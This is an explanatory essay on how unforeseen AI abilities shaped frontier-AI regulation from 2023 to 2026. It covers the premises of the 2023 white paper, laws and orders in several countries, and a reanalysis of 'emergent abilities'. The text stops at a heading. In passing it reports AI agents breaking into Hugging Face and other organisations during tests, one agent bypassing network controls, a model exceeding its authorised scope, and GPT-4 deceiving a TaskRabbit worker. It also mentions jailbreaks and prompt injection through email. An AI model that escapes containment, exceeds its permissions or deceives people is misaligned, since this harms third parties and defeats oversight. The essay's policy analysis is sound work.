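2. Some of these abilities could cause severe harm.
3. Acting only after release is too late.
4. Developers left alone will not do enough.
5. The models at issue can be identified in advance.

Therefore, duties should apply to the developers of these models before anyone knows what the models can do.

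Someone could accept all five premises and still disagree about how heavy the duties should be. The authors disagreed among themselves on some points, and a note on authorship says that those listed do not necessarily endorse every claim.

### Abilities nobody foresaw

Anderljung and colleagues call premise 1 the Unexpected Capabilities Problem. To support it, they cite sudden gains in skills such as modular arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian, while acknowledging a dispute over whether such jumps are real. They argue that nobody can test a general-purpose model exhaustively, because there are too many tasks it might do well. They also point to post-deployment enhancements, meaning changes after release such as fine-tuning (further training on specialised data), new tools, and better prompts, which developers can have a model write and compare.

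Each of these involves a different kind of surprise. Sudden gains make an ability unforeseen (a), incomplete testing leaves it undetected (b), and enhancements add it later (c). A footnote also gives evidence of abilities arriving early (d), since scores on several tests had risen faster than forecasters expected. Premise 1 therefore does not rest on sudden gains alone, but testing before release can address only some of these surprises.

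Until then, companies had learned much of what their models could do by releasing them. The white paper quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that a developer has to deploy a model to a million people to discover some of its abilities. If he is right, one of the best ways to find a dangerous ability also gives many people access to it. Releasing a model to a few users first reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

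Two months earlier, in May, Shevlane, Farquhar and 19 colleagues (2023) had started from the same premise in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*. They warned that a developer could train a model skilled in deception, cyberattacks or weapons design without seeking any of those skills. Small models are an imperfect warning, they added, not only because of sudden gains but also because performance on some tasks gets worse as models grow and then improves, in a U-shape. A developer who stopped measuring at the bottom of the U would draw the wrong conclusion about the next model.

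### Severe harm

For premise 2, Anderljung, Schuett and Trager give four examples of sufficiently dangerous abilities in *Frontier AI Regulation*, their summary of the white paper: designing chemical weapons, exploiting flaws in safety-critical software, producing persuasive disinformation at scale and evading human control. They call the probability that the next generation of models will have such abilities "ambiguous" but high enough to justify targeted regulation. The white paper counts an ability as dangerous only if access to the model significantly raises the risk above what it would be without the model, so weapon instructions that anyone can find in a library would not qualify.

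Shevlane and colleagues define extreme harm as, for example, tens of thousands of deaths, hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or disruption on the scale of a war between states. They cite a 2022 survey in which 36 per cent of AI researchers thought AI could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. This result supports the "could" in premise 2 but little more, because the question covered a whole century and did not cover whether the catastrophe would come from an ability that had surprised anyone.

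Researchers already knew in 2023 what kinds of danger to look for, which limits how surprising these abilities can be. Shevlane and colleagues listed nine dangerous abilities that year, from cyber-offence to a model's ability to copy itself to other computers. Researchers did not know which model would have which ability, or when, but testing can reduce that uncertainty more easily than it could reduce complete ignorance. Shevlane and colleagues accept, though, that nobody can anticipate every route to harm.

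### Why after release may be too late

Premise 3 combines two further problems from the white paper. The Deployment Safety Problem is that a released model is hard to keep from causing harm because people keep finding new ways around its safeguards. Users find prompts that get round a model's refusals, and attackers can hide instructions in an email that an AI assistant will read and follow. An unexpected ability makes this worse because a developer cannot design a specific safeguard against an ability it does not know about.

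The Proliferation Problem is that models spread. Training a frontier model cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023, but running one costs far less, so many more people can misuse a model than can build it. Meta announced its LLaMA model in February 2023 and let researchers apply for the parameters. Within a week, users had posted them on several websites. In March, Stanford researchers spent less than $600 on an attempt to recreate ChatGPT by training a version of LLaMA on text from an OpenAI model, although later research suggested that such imitations do not match the original. Anderljung and colleagues say that their examples are not necessarily typical and that some were harmless, but the examples show how a developer might publish a model before learning of a reason not to.

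The point at which it is too late to act depends on how a developer releases a model. Nobody can recall parameters that thousands of people have downloaded. A company that runs a model on its own computers can add safeguards or withdraw it, and the white paper recommends that developers keep the legal and technical means to do so quickly. For models run this way, premise 3 is true only of harm that happens before the company notices.

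Harm can also occur before a model is released. Thieves may steal a model during development, and companies use models internally long before selling them. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack.

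### Whether developers do enough by themselves

Anderljung and colleagues judged that self-regulation would probably be insufficient for frontier models, but gave little direct evidence for this. They saw voluntary standards mainly as a base that governments could later build on. Shevlane and colleagues describe how competition could weaken self-regulation. A developer that sees a rival's test results may learn that it has fallen behind and cut its safety work to catch up.

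The record in 2023 was better than premise 4 suggests. The evaluations team at the Alignment Research Center, which later became METR, tested whether GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude could spread by themselves before the models were widely released, although no law required it. The white paper also cites a survey of 51 experts, of whom 98 per cent agreed that leading developers should assess risks before deployment and 93 per cent agreed that they should pause development if they detected sufficiently dangerous abilities. People in the field mostly agreed on good practice, but it was unclear whether companies would follow it when it became expensive.

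Evidence from 2026 is mixed. In February, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The pledge was part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for matching safeguards to abilities. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Transformer headlined its account *The end of voluntary pauses* (February 2026).

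Several voluntary pauses followed within months. In early August OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, then unreleased, had reached the "critical" level of cyber ability in its own safety rules. It paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet strengthened controls, according to Reuters (*OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*, August 2026). After the Hugging Face attack it also stopped some reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, Axios reported (*OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, August 2026). Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) announced that the company had halted external cyber evaluations and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. A month earlier, Anthropic had disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured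 tests.

In September OpenAI went further and said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, after an agent in a training run bypassed network controls, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026). It then shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026).

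These pauses refute the claim that only a government can make a leading developer stop. The August restrictions on Astra are the best evidence against premise 4, because OpenAI acted on a danger it could not rule out, as the 2023 authors wanted. But most of the other pauses came after agents had already broken into systems or escaped their limits. The companies also decided for themselves when to resume, and OpenAI began releasing Astra to selected customers on 3 September.

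Anthropic's policy change matters more for the future than for these episodes, because it makes a pause depend on the company's position in the race. That is close to the pressure Shevlane and colleagues described. A modest version of Premise 4 therefore holds. Companies sometimes stop, but outsiders cannot count on it when a rival is close behind. This supports a binding minimum standard for all companies, so that a careful one does not lose ground by meeting it, but it does not yet show that an authority must approve each model.

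### Models that could be dangerous

The white paper defines frontier models to include those that *could* have dangerous abilities. If the definition covered only models that *do* have them, a developer would have no duty to look for a dangerous ability until it had already found one, and the rules would not cover the surprises that prompted the argument.

A definition that covers models that "could" be dangerous requires somebody to judge how likely the danger is before the model exists. Some of the authors preferred to cover any project that aims at new and broad abilities, for instance by using more training compute than any model already in use. Developers know beforehand how much compute they plan to use, although whether compute is a good proxy for danger is a separate question. Shevlane and colleagues instead define the frontier by abilities close to or above those of the best existing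 models, together with some novelty in scale, design or behaviour. They concede that comparing average abilities would take many judgement calls, and a regulator could make the comparison with confidence only once the model was at least partly trained.

Premise 5 also assumes that frontier models remain expensive. Anderljung, Schuett and Trager expected each to cost at least hundreds of millions of dollars in compute, so the rules would apply to only a handful of rich companies. According to the white paper, governments might have to put more effort into regulating use and defending against attacks if millions of people could train such models.

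### What the white paper would require

Anderljung and colleagues propose three building blocks for a regulatory system. Experts, companies, academics and consumer representatives would develop safety standards, which could later become law. Regulators would get information about AI development through disclosure, audits and protection for whistleblowers. Governments would secure compliance through measures ranging from voluntary certification to fines and licences.

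The proposed standards would have developers assess each model for dangerous abilities and for controllability, meaning how reliably it does what its developer or user intends. Outside experts would also examine the model, with enough time and access to imitate a determined user. Developers might test checkpoints during training. After release, they would run a lighter assessment regularly, perhaps every three months, to account for new enhancements.

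The results would then determine how the developer could release the model. The white paper sketches four outcomes:

| Assessment | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| No severe risk | A chatbot that answers elementary-school biology questions | No extra restrictions under frontier rules |
| No severe risk found, but much uncertainty | An assistant that reads and synthesises scientific literature as well as a person but has no new insights | Keep the parameters from high-risk parties and monitor new enhancements, perhaps for 12 months |
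| Some severe risks, some safe uses | An assistant that helps to create vaccines but could also predict which pathogens would escape them | Check users' identities, limit fine-tuning, prohibit some uses and monitor closely |
| Severe risks that safeguards cannot reliably contain | An assistant that can design a pandemic pathogen and order its manufacture | Do not deploy, protect against theft and consider deleting the model |

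The category for uncertain cases deals most directly with capability surprise, because the developer keeps some control over the model while others try to draw out more capability than the testers did. Twelve months is an illustrative figure, and an enhancement could still appear later, which is one reason to repeat the assessments.

Shevlane and colleagues add a procedure that starts before training. Developers would test earlier and smaller models, forecast the results of the planned run and test again at regular intervals during it. If the results were worrying, developers could delay the run, change the training method or build a weaker model. Shevlane and colleagues also suggest that regulation could set a minimum time for evaluation before release, and that even internal use of a highly capable model might require testing first.

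The white paper presents licensing as an option for the highest-risk activities, where evidence points to possible large-scale harm and other approaches look inadequate. A developer might need a licence to deploy a model widely, as a drug company needs approval to sell a medicine. It might also need one to develop the model, because a model could be stolen or used internally before it is widely deployed. The paper compares a development licence to the special certificate that experimental aircraft need in the United States. It also warns that requiring licences for the systems of 2023 could burden developers out of proportion to the risk.

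They also named dangers in their own proposal. Licences could concentrate power in the companies that hold them, and governments could abuse the power to refuse them. Companies might capture the regulator, because they have much of the expertise, or move to countries with looser rules. Rules made too early could lock in poor standards, and heavy rules could slow safety research. The paper's suggested remedies include independent expertise, waiting periods before regulators take jobs in the industry, and subsidies for smaller firms. In their summary, Anderljung, Schuett and Trager left open whether licensing was warranted or even feasible at the time, and called suspicion of the industry co-authors "healthy".

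### The calls for a pause and for licences

Others drew stronger conclusions from the same premise. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter of 22 March, asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and called on governments to impose a moratorium if they refused. The signatories wanted to step back from a race towards "unpredictable black-box models with emergent capabilities". During the pause, companies and independent experts would write shared safety protocols to make systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The letter also called for new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, and liability for harm.

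Unpredictability alone does not justify a halt. The signatories also needed to show that companies could not write the protocols while training continued, or that training the next model before the protocols were ready was too dangerous. Their standard of proof is also hard to meet through testing, because a test establishes only a lower bound on a model's abilities, and six months of work on protocols would not have changed that.

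On 16 May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. He suggested combining licensing and testing requirements for models above a threshold of capabilities, The Washington Times (2023) reported. Asked what he would do first, he proposed a new agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke licences, according to Fox News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman invites federal regulation on artificial intelligence*. He also wanted safety standards built around evaluations of dangerous abilities. PBS's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman testifies before Senate Judiciary Committee* (2023) described the licensing body as either American or global.

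Altman saw two ways to decide who needed a licence, which the law firm Pillsbury summarised as tiers based on a model's size and thresholds based on what it can do. Under the second, for example, models that can persuade or manipulate people would be in the strictest tier. Altman preferred this approach. It fits the danger better, but it would work only for a licence to release a model, because abilities can't be tested before training.

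The other witnesses disagreed over whether to regulate the technology itself. Gary Marcus, like Altman, wanted a dedicated regulator and compared it to the US Food and Drug Administration. Christina Montgomery of IBM asked Congress to regulate specific uses instead, the Associated Press (2023) reported. The white paper's objection to this approach is that rules for hospitals or power stations do not reach criminals, who may gain access to a dangerous ability without working in any regulated sector.

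Altman's proposal impressed the subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, who told reporters that Altman was "night and day compared to other CEOs". Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI* reported the remark but urged more patience. By May 2025 Altman was asking Congress for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down", according to Fortune (2025). In September 2026 OpenAI called for mandatory national rules (Reuters, *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*). A company's support for regulation can change as quickly as its voluntary commitments, and an established company may also benefit from rules that newcomers find hard to afford.

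### Testing or licensing

If all five premises are true, nobody knows what the next model can do, and its developer has too little reason to find out. Mandatory testing helps with both problems because it produces knowledge about the model's abilities and requires the developer to look for them. Notification also helps, because it tells a regulator when there is something to test. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) later listed duties for frontier developers, starting with risk assessments that include evaluations for dangerous abilities.

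A licensing authority would have to rely largely on the same tests, and it would miss the same hidden abilities. One situation where requiring permission adds protection is when the tests reveal a danger and the developer wants to release the model anyway. A power to block that release would be enough, and most models would never need permission. Shevlane and colleagues recommend something similar: mandatory outside audits, a formal system for reporting results, and rules making clear that developers should not deploy models that pose extreme risks. They mention approval before a risky training run only as a possibility "in mature governance regimes".

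In the other situation, the tests find nothing, but the authority refuses because it still has doubts. None of the five premises settles how much doubt is acceptable, whether the authority can judge it competently, or whether the harm avoided outweighs the benefits delayed. The best case for licensing combines premises 3 and 4. Nobody can undo the publication of a model's parameters, and it seems reckless to leave that decision to a company in a race. This argument is weaker for a model the company can withdraw.

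Testing carries risks too. Shevlane and colleagues warn that people may trust the results too much, and that developers may train models to pass the tests, as Volkswagen designed cars to pass emissions checks. Published results could also show hostile groups what is possible. A badly run test can itself cause harm. Shevlane and colleagues give a mild example from 2023, in which testers had GPT-4 write deceptive messages to a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs. The agents that attacked Hugging Face three years later were also taking a test. A legal duty to look for dangerous abilities would therefore need rules on how developers contain their models during testing.

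## Unforeseen abilities as a reason in government documents

Governments took up the argument within months of the 2023 white paper. In late October and early November 2023, Britain published a discussion paper on frontier AI, President Biden signed an executive order, and 28 countries and the European Union agreed a joint declaration at Bletchley Park. Laws in the EU and California followed. These documents all address abilities that somebody might not know about, but they differ in the kind of surprise they focus on and the duties they base on it.

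### Sudden jumps in a British discussion paper

The UK government's *Frontier AI*, written in October 2023 for the Bletchley summit, stays closest to the research of 2022. It describes cases in which models "were not showing any signs of improvement before a certain scale" and then improved suddenly, and adds in the same sentence that "the interpretation of these examples is contested". One footnote cites Wei and colleagues for the jumps, and the next cites the challenge by Schaeffer and colleagues. The report also reprints Wei and colleagues' graphs.

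The officials then made a weaker claim that did not rely on the jumps and is easier to defend. They wrote that, "in any case", nobody could reliably predict "which specific new capabilities a frontier AI model will gain" from more compute.

The paper also covers other kinds of surprise. Abilities "have appeared faster than we expected", which makes them early (d). Users often discover an ability only after release, so it was undetected until then (b). Better prompts, tools, scaffolds and training data can add abilities later (c), and so can having several AI systems work together.

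The evidence for these claims is uneven. The only footnote for the claim that researchers and users "frequently uncover surprising capabilities" missed by tests before release cites *The Reversal Curse* (2023). *The Reversal Curse* reports a surprising inability: a model trained on "A is B" fails to learn that "B is A". The officials may still have been right about undetected abilities, but this study does not support them. The officials also acknowledged that AI had fallen short of expert predictions in some fields.

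They concluded only that governments should support more research, and stated that the paper was not government policy. Some of their reasons had nothing to do with surprise. Others bear part of the harm that developers cause, competition may lead developers to neglect safety, and nobody had yet set adequate safety standards. These reasons support premise 4, that developers left alone will not do enough.

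### Poor understanding as a reason to cooperate

Days later, *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) gave a shorter reason. It attributed the risks of misuse and loss of control partly to abilities that are "not fully understood and are therefore hard to predict". This reason applies even without a sudden jump in abilities, because people who do not understand a model can neither forecast its abilities (a) nor be confident that they have found them all (b). The declaration did not mention the dispute over emergence.

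*The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety* also uses "unforeseen" in a different sense, warning of "unforeseen risks" from the ability to manipulate content or generate deceptive content. That ability was already well known in 2023, but the governments that signed the declaration could not foresee how people would use it. Testing a model would reveal little about this kind of risk.

The Bletchley Declaration created no legal duties. It said developers had a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety and encouraged them to be open about how they would monitor harmful abilities. *Comment on the Bletchley Declaration* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) welcomed the phrase about responsibility as correct. Governments mainly committed to research. In a press release, the UK government justified a shared scientific network on the grounds that the abilities of these models "are not fully understood". A ministerial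 statement to the UK Parliament added two British projects, the AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) and a report on the state of the science led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio.

Bengio's report became the International AI Safety Report. The January 2025 edition made surprise central, arguing that rapid, unpredictable AI progress forces policymakers to choose between acting on thin evidence and waiting until it may be too late. It called this choice the "evidence dilemma" but did not recommend particular policies. The 2026 edition lists abilities that emerge unpredictably as one of several technical difficulties, along with the evaluation gap and poor understanding of how models work inside.

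At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised more than governments had by signing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They agreed to assess their models' risks before release and, where appropriate, before and during training. They also agreed to define an intolerable level of risk, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep it below that level. The companies did not cite unforeseen abilities as a reason for these promises, although they reserved the right to change their methods as the science developed. Assessing a model repeatedly is most useful if its abilities may have gone undetected (b) or been added since the last test (c). The commitments were voluntary, and Anthropic, one of the signatories, dropped a similar pledge from its own policy in February 2026.

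### Abilities that someone could add or keep private

On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, an instruction to federal agencies published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). It applied to "dual-use foundation models", and defined one as a large general-purpose model that "exhibits, or could be easily modified to exhibit" high performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's examples were helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, finding and exploiting software flaws, and evading human control through deception.

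The words "could be easily modified" extend the definition to abilities added later (c). The order also covered models trained to refuse dangerous requests, so a developer could not avoid the definition by adding such safeguards. But an ability that someone could add only through long and expensive further training would probably not count, because the modification would not be easy.

Companies that were developing such a model, or had shown that they intended to, had to report to the government their training plans, who held the model's parameters, how the parameters were protected, and the results of red teaming. Until federal guidance on testing existed, they had to report only the tests they had run. Because these duties required notification and disclosure, they mainly addressed undisclosed abilities (e).

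Other provisions dealt with abilities that nobody had found yet. The order defined red teaming to include a search for "unforeseen or undesirable system behaviors", which addresses undetected abilities (b). It also directed the Department of Energy to build tests for "near-term extrapolations of AI systems' capabilities", so that officials would be ready for abilities that models did not yet have. The reporting duty covered *potential* dual-use models, identified for the time being by training compute, so it could apply before anyone knew what a model could do. Biden cited the speed of progress, the opacity of AI systems and the danger to national security, but he did not argue that AI abilities appear suddenly.

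The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office, 20 January 2025. He signed his own order on frontier models on 2 June 2026, two months after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, though he did not mention that model. In the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), he wrote that advanced AI abilities strengthen the country but bring "new national security considerations".

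Under Trump's order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", based on classified tests of their cyber skills. A developer may then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to other trusted partners. Earlier drafts set 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The arrangement can uncover an undetected (b) or undisclosed (e) cyber skill if the developer takes part, but an unexpected skill in biology would not make a model covered. Trump also specified that nothing in this part of the order authorises mandatory licensing.

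### High ability and foreseeable harm

EU lawmakers gave their reasons for the AI Act in its recitals, the numbered statements that precede the binding articles. They justify regulating the most advanced general-purpose models mainly by how capable the models are. According to the European Commission's *Recital 111*, "systemic risks result from particularly high capabilities". A model can therefore pose such a risk even if its abilities were foreseen.

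Surprise is a secondary reason for the rules. Lawmakers wrote in the same recital that the full range of a model's abilities "could be better understood after its placing on the market", or when other companies start to build on it. That covers undetected abilities (b) and some of those added later (c), and it resembles Amodei's remark about deploying a model to a million people. Since nobody can measure every ability beforehand, the lawmakers used training compute as an approximation and presumed that a model above a set amount poses systemic risk. The Commission can also designate models below that amount as posing systemic risk, considering factors such as their autonomy and the tools they can use.

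The EU AI Act is better suited to a known danger that appears unexpectedly in a particular model than to a harm that nobody has thought of. Recital 110 defines systemic risks to include "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects". A company can foresee that some model will eventually help people make biological weapons without knowing whether its next model will. The recital names many such dangers, including cyberattacks and models that copy themselves, and notes that risks can arise at any point in a model's life.

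The duties match this reasoning. A developer must notify the EU's AI Office within two weeks of learning that a model will meet the criteria, which can be before training has finished. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* shows that lawmakers thought this feasible because developers allocate compute well in advance. The articles then require developers to test the model, reduce systemic risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents, but developers do not have to wait for approval before release.

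In July 2025 the EU added a voluntary code, the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, to help developers show that they comply. Bengio led one of its working groups, and Markus Anderljung, first author of the 2023 white paper, was a vice-chair of another. The code's safety chapter invokes the precautionary principle for risks where "the lack or quality of scientific data does not yet permit a complete assessment", and concludes that companies should extrapolate from trends in research and adoption when they identify risks.

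The code's measures address all five kinds of surprise. Companies estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level any of their models has reached, which helps with unforeseen (a) and early (d) abilities. They run light tests at set points, such as after a certain time or amount of training compute, which can catch undetected abilities (b). They keep monitoring the model after release, and their assessments must account for software that others may build around it and the compute used to run it (c). They give the AI Office an unredacted copy of their safety framework within five business days of confirming it, which makes undisclosed abilities less likely (e).

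It is less certain whether the AI Office can use this information. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the drafting chairs and vice-chairs warned that it was "nobody's job" there to follow frontier developments. They asked for a team to do this and 100 staff in the AI safety unit. They expected the duties to cover only about 5 to 15 companies, so the number of forecasts would be manageable. But judging the forecasts takes people who understand how the models are built.

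### What developers do not disclose

In 2024 California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a strict bill on frontier models, and asked a group of experts for advice. In June 2025 they published the California Report on Frontier AI Policy, which argues that governments may act on well-founded predictions of harm as well as on harm already observed. It recommends transparency, outside evaluation, whistleblower protection and a system for reporting incidents.

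Newsom signed SB 53 that September. Legislators cited the experts' report in their findings, the statement of reasons at the start of the law, as evidence of growing abilities that could pose catastrophic risk. Their main complaint, quoted here from the copy of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), was that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient". They were therefore most concerned with the undisclosed kind of surprise (e), and this finding also supports premise 4.

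Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new model, they must publish summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their *internal* use of frontier models, normally every three months. Unlike a law that applied only at release, this gives officials some information about models the public has never seen, such as OpenAI's unreleased mathematics model, though only about their catastrophic risks.

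Legislators also wrote that incident reports would help the government respond "in the event that advanced capabilities emerge" and threaten the public, but the law only partly serves this purpose. Three of the four kinds of reportable incident require actual harm, such as death or injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. A company that found during testing that its model could design a dangerous pathogen would have to include this in its risk summaries but would not have to report it within the 15 days allowed for incidents.

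### How much weight surprise carries

| Document | Main wording on unknown abilities | Kind of surprise | Measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK discussion paper (2023) | Sudden gains, "contested"; specific abilities not reliably predictable | a, b, c, d | Research |
| Bletchley Declaration (2023) | Abilities "not fully understood" | a, b | Research and voluntary openness |
| Executive Order 14110 (2023, revoked) | Abilities a model has or could easily gain | b, c, e | Notification and disclosure |
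| Seoul commitments (2024) | None; methods may change with the science | b, c (implied) | Voluntary testing and risk limits |
| EU AI Act (2024) | Abilities better understood after release | b, c | Notification, testing and incident reports |
| EU Code of Practice (2025) | Scientific data may be incomplete | a to e | Voluntary forecasts, repeated tests and monitoring |
| SB 53 (2025) | Reporting is inconsistent; advanced abilities may "emerge" | Mainly e | Disclosure and incident reports |
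| Executive Order 14409 (2026) | Abilities evolve and raise new security concerns | b, e (cyber only) | Voluntary access for the government |

None of these documents relies on surprise alone. The British paper, the Bletchley Declaration and the International AI Safety Report give it the most weight and ask governments to do the least. The binding rules rely more on how dangerous an ability would be, how widely a model would spread, or what companies were failing to report. This is probably because a legislator must state what a company should have done, and it is hard to blame a company for missing something that nobody could have foreseen. Both the EU and California therefore define the risks they regulate partly by whether they are foreseeable.

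The wording moved towards uncertainty and weak evidence, but governments had never relied much on sudden emergence. Only the British officials used it explicitly, and they immediately noted that it was disputed. The declarations, orders and laws in the table do not mention the dispute, and did not need to, since they do not claim that abilities appear in jumps. The Californian legislators who wrote of abilities that "emerge" seem to have meant only that such abilities might appear. Governments had cited poor understanding from the start, at Bletchley. In 2025 the language became more specific, with the evidence dilemma, the EU's precautionary principle and a finding in SB 53 that called for a "robust and transparent evidence environment". The reanalyses may have contributed to this change, but part of it reflects the type of document, because a discussion paper has room for a scientific dispute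 that a law would usually leave out.

### The duties in October 2026

The EU and California impose binding duties, but the US federal government imposes no comparable ones. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, including through fines. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). New York's RAISE Act, which also covers frontier models, takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026). Trump criticised "excessive State regulation" in a December 2025 executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, but such an order cannot by itself repeal a state law. On 29 September 2026 he and six companies, including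 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (September 2026). On 4 October he chose Jay Clayton to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar* (October 2026).

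## Reanalyses of emergent abilities

The dispute that British officials footnoted in October 2023 began that April, when three Stanford researchers questioned the sudden gains reported in 2022. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued that the way researchers mark answers can make a model's test score stay near zero and then shoot up, even though its skill grows steadily. Such an apparent jump is a metric artifact. The paper won an Outstanding Paper award at NeurIPS 2023, a leading machine-learning conference.

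Wei and colleagues claimed that emergent abilities appear sharply as models grow, and that no one can predict the model size at which they will appear. Schaeffer and colleagues treated these as two separate claims. A sharp rise can still be predictable, so evidence for one claim does not settle the other.

### How a steady gain can look like a jump

Suppose a test asks for an answer ten tokens long and gives a mark only if all ten are right. Let p be the probability that the model gets any one token right, and suppose that errors are independent, so that a mistake on one token makes a mistake on the next no more or less likely. The model then gets two tokens right with probability p × p, three with p × p × p, and all L tokens of an answer with probability

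exact-match success = p^L

For L = 10, this gives:

| Probability that one token is right (p) | Average number of wrong tokens in ten | Chance that all ten are right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5.0 | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 2.0 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 1.0 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 90% |

As p rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the model's average number of mistakes per answer falls from five to two, but its exact-match score reaches only 11 per cent. As p rises from 0.9 to 0.99, the average falls by less than one mistake, but the score rises by 55 percentage points. Someone who saw only the scores would think the model had suddenly learned the task.

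The scaling law relates a model's loss to its size. If the loss rises by one point each time a token's probability halves, then the probability p of a correct token is 2^(−loss), and the probability of an exact match on an answer of L tokens is 2^(−L × loss). When the loss on the answers falls smoothly as models grow, p rises smoothly, but the exact-match score stays near zero for small models and climbs steeply later, especially for longer answers.

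Small tests make an ability seem to emerge more suddenly than it does. If a model has an independent 0.5 chance of getting each token right, it gets a ten-token answer exactly right about one time in a thousand. On a test of 100 such questions it would score zero about nine times in ten, and so appear to have no ability at all.

Multiple-choice tests have a sharper cut-off, because a model gets a mark only if it gives the right option the highest probability. Suppose a model gives the right option 20 per cent and each of three wrong options about 27 per cent, so it gets the question wrong. If a larger model gives the right option 30 per cent and the others about 23 per cent each, it gets the question right. A gain of ten percentage points has raised the score on that question from 0 to 1.

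The derivation has two weak points. First, it assumes that errors are independent, which Schaeffer and colleagues admit in a footnote is not really true. In an extreme case, a model that gets half its answers perfect and the other half entirely wrong has p = 0.5 but an exact-match score of 50 per cent, far above the 0.1 per cent in the table. The formula therefore explains the shape of a jump better than its size. Second, the derivation assumes that the loss on the answers falls smoothly. The loss on sums alone could drop suddenly without noticeably changing the overall average, and only experiments can show whether it does.

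### Rescoring, counting and manufacturing jumps

Schaeffer and colleagues began with GPT-3 because they could query it directly. They tested the four sizes then available, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. When only exact answers counted, the models showed the familiar jump on answers of four or five digits. They then scored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens that must be added, deleted or replaced to correct the answer, and performance improved smoothly with size. When they returned to exact scoring with many more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance.

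Their evidence for smoothness comes from four models, with none between 6.7 and 175 billion parameters. Rescoring cannot fill that gap.

Next they surveyed BIG-Bench, the collection of tests that Wei and colleagues had sorted by hand. Of the 39 metrics its contributors preferred, at most 5 showed a jump. In the hand-sorted list, more than 92 per cent of the emergent abilities appeared under just two metrics, exact string match and the multiple-choice mark described above. That figure would be more informative if we also knew what proportion of all tasks use those two metrics, because widely used metrics would account for more emergent abilities anyway. They also had Google's LaMDA results on some multiple-choice tasks rescored with the Brier score, which measures the squared gap between the probabilities a model assigns and the correct answer, and the jumps disappeared.

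They raised a statistical worry too. BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families, and with so many combinations a few will show a jump by chance. (The paper puts the total at about a million, but those figures multiply to roughly 90,000.)

Finally, they deliberately produced jumps in models that process images, where they knew of no earlier reports of sudden abilities. They trained small networks of increasing size to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they counted only the reconstructions with an error below a chosen cut-off, the networks seemed to gain the ability abruptly. They got the same effect with handwritten characters by giving credit only when a network classified every image in a group correctly. These experiments show that a metric can create a jump, but not that a metric created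 any particular jump in a language model.

The paper's conclusion is narrower than its title. Schaeffer and colleagues wrote that some of the emergent abilities claimed so far appear to be mirages, but that the paper should not be read as claiming that language models cannot have emergent abilities. They could not query PaLM or Gopher, which produced several of the 2022 examples, because the companies kept those models private.

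### Objections to the rescoring

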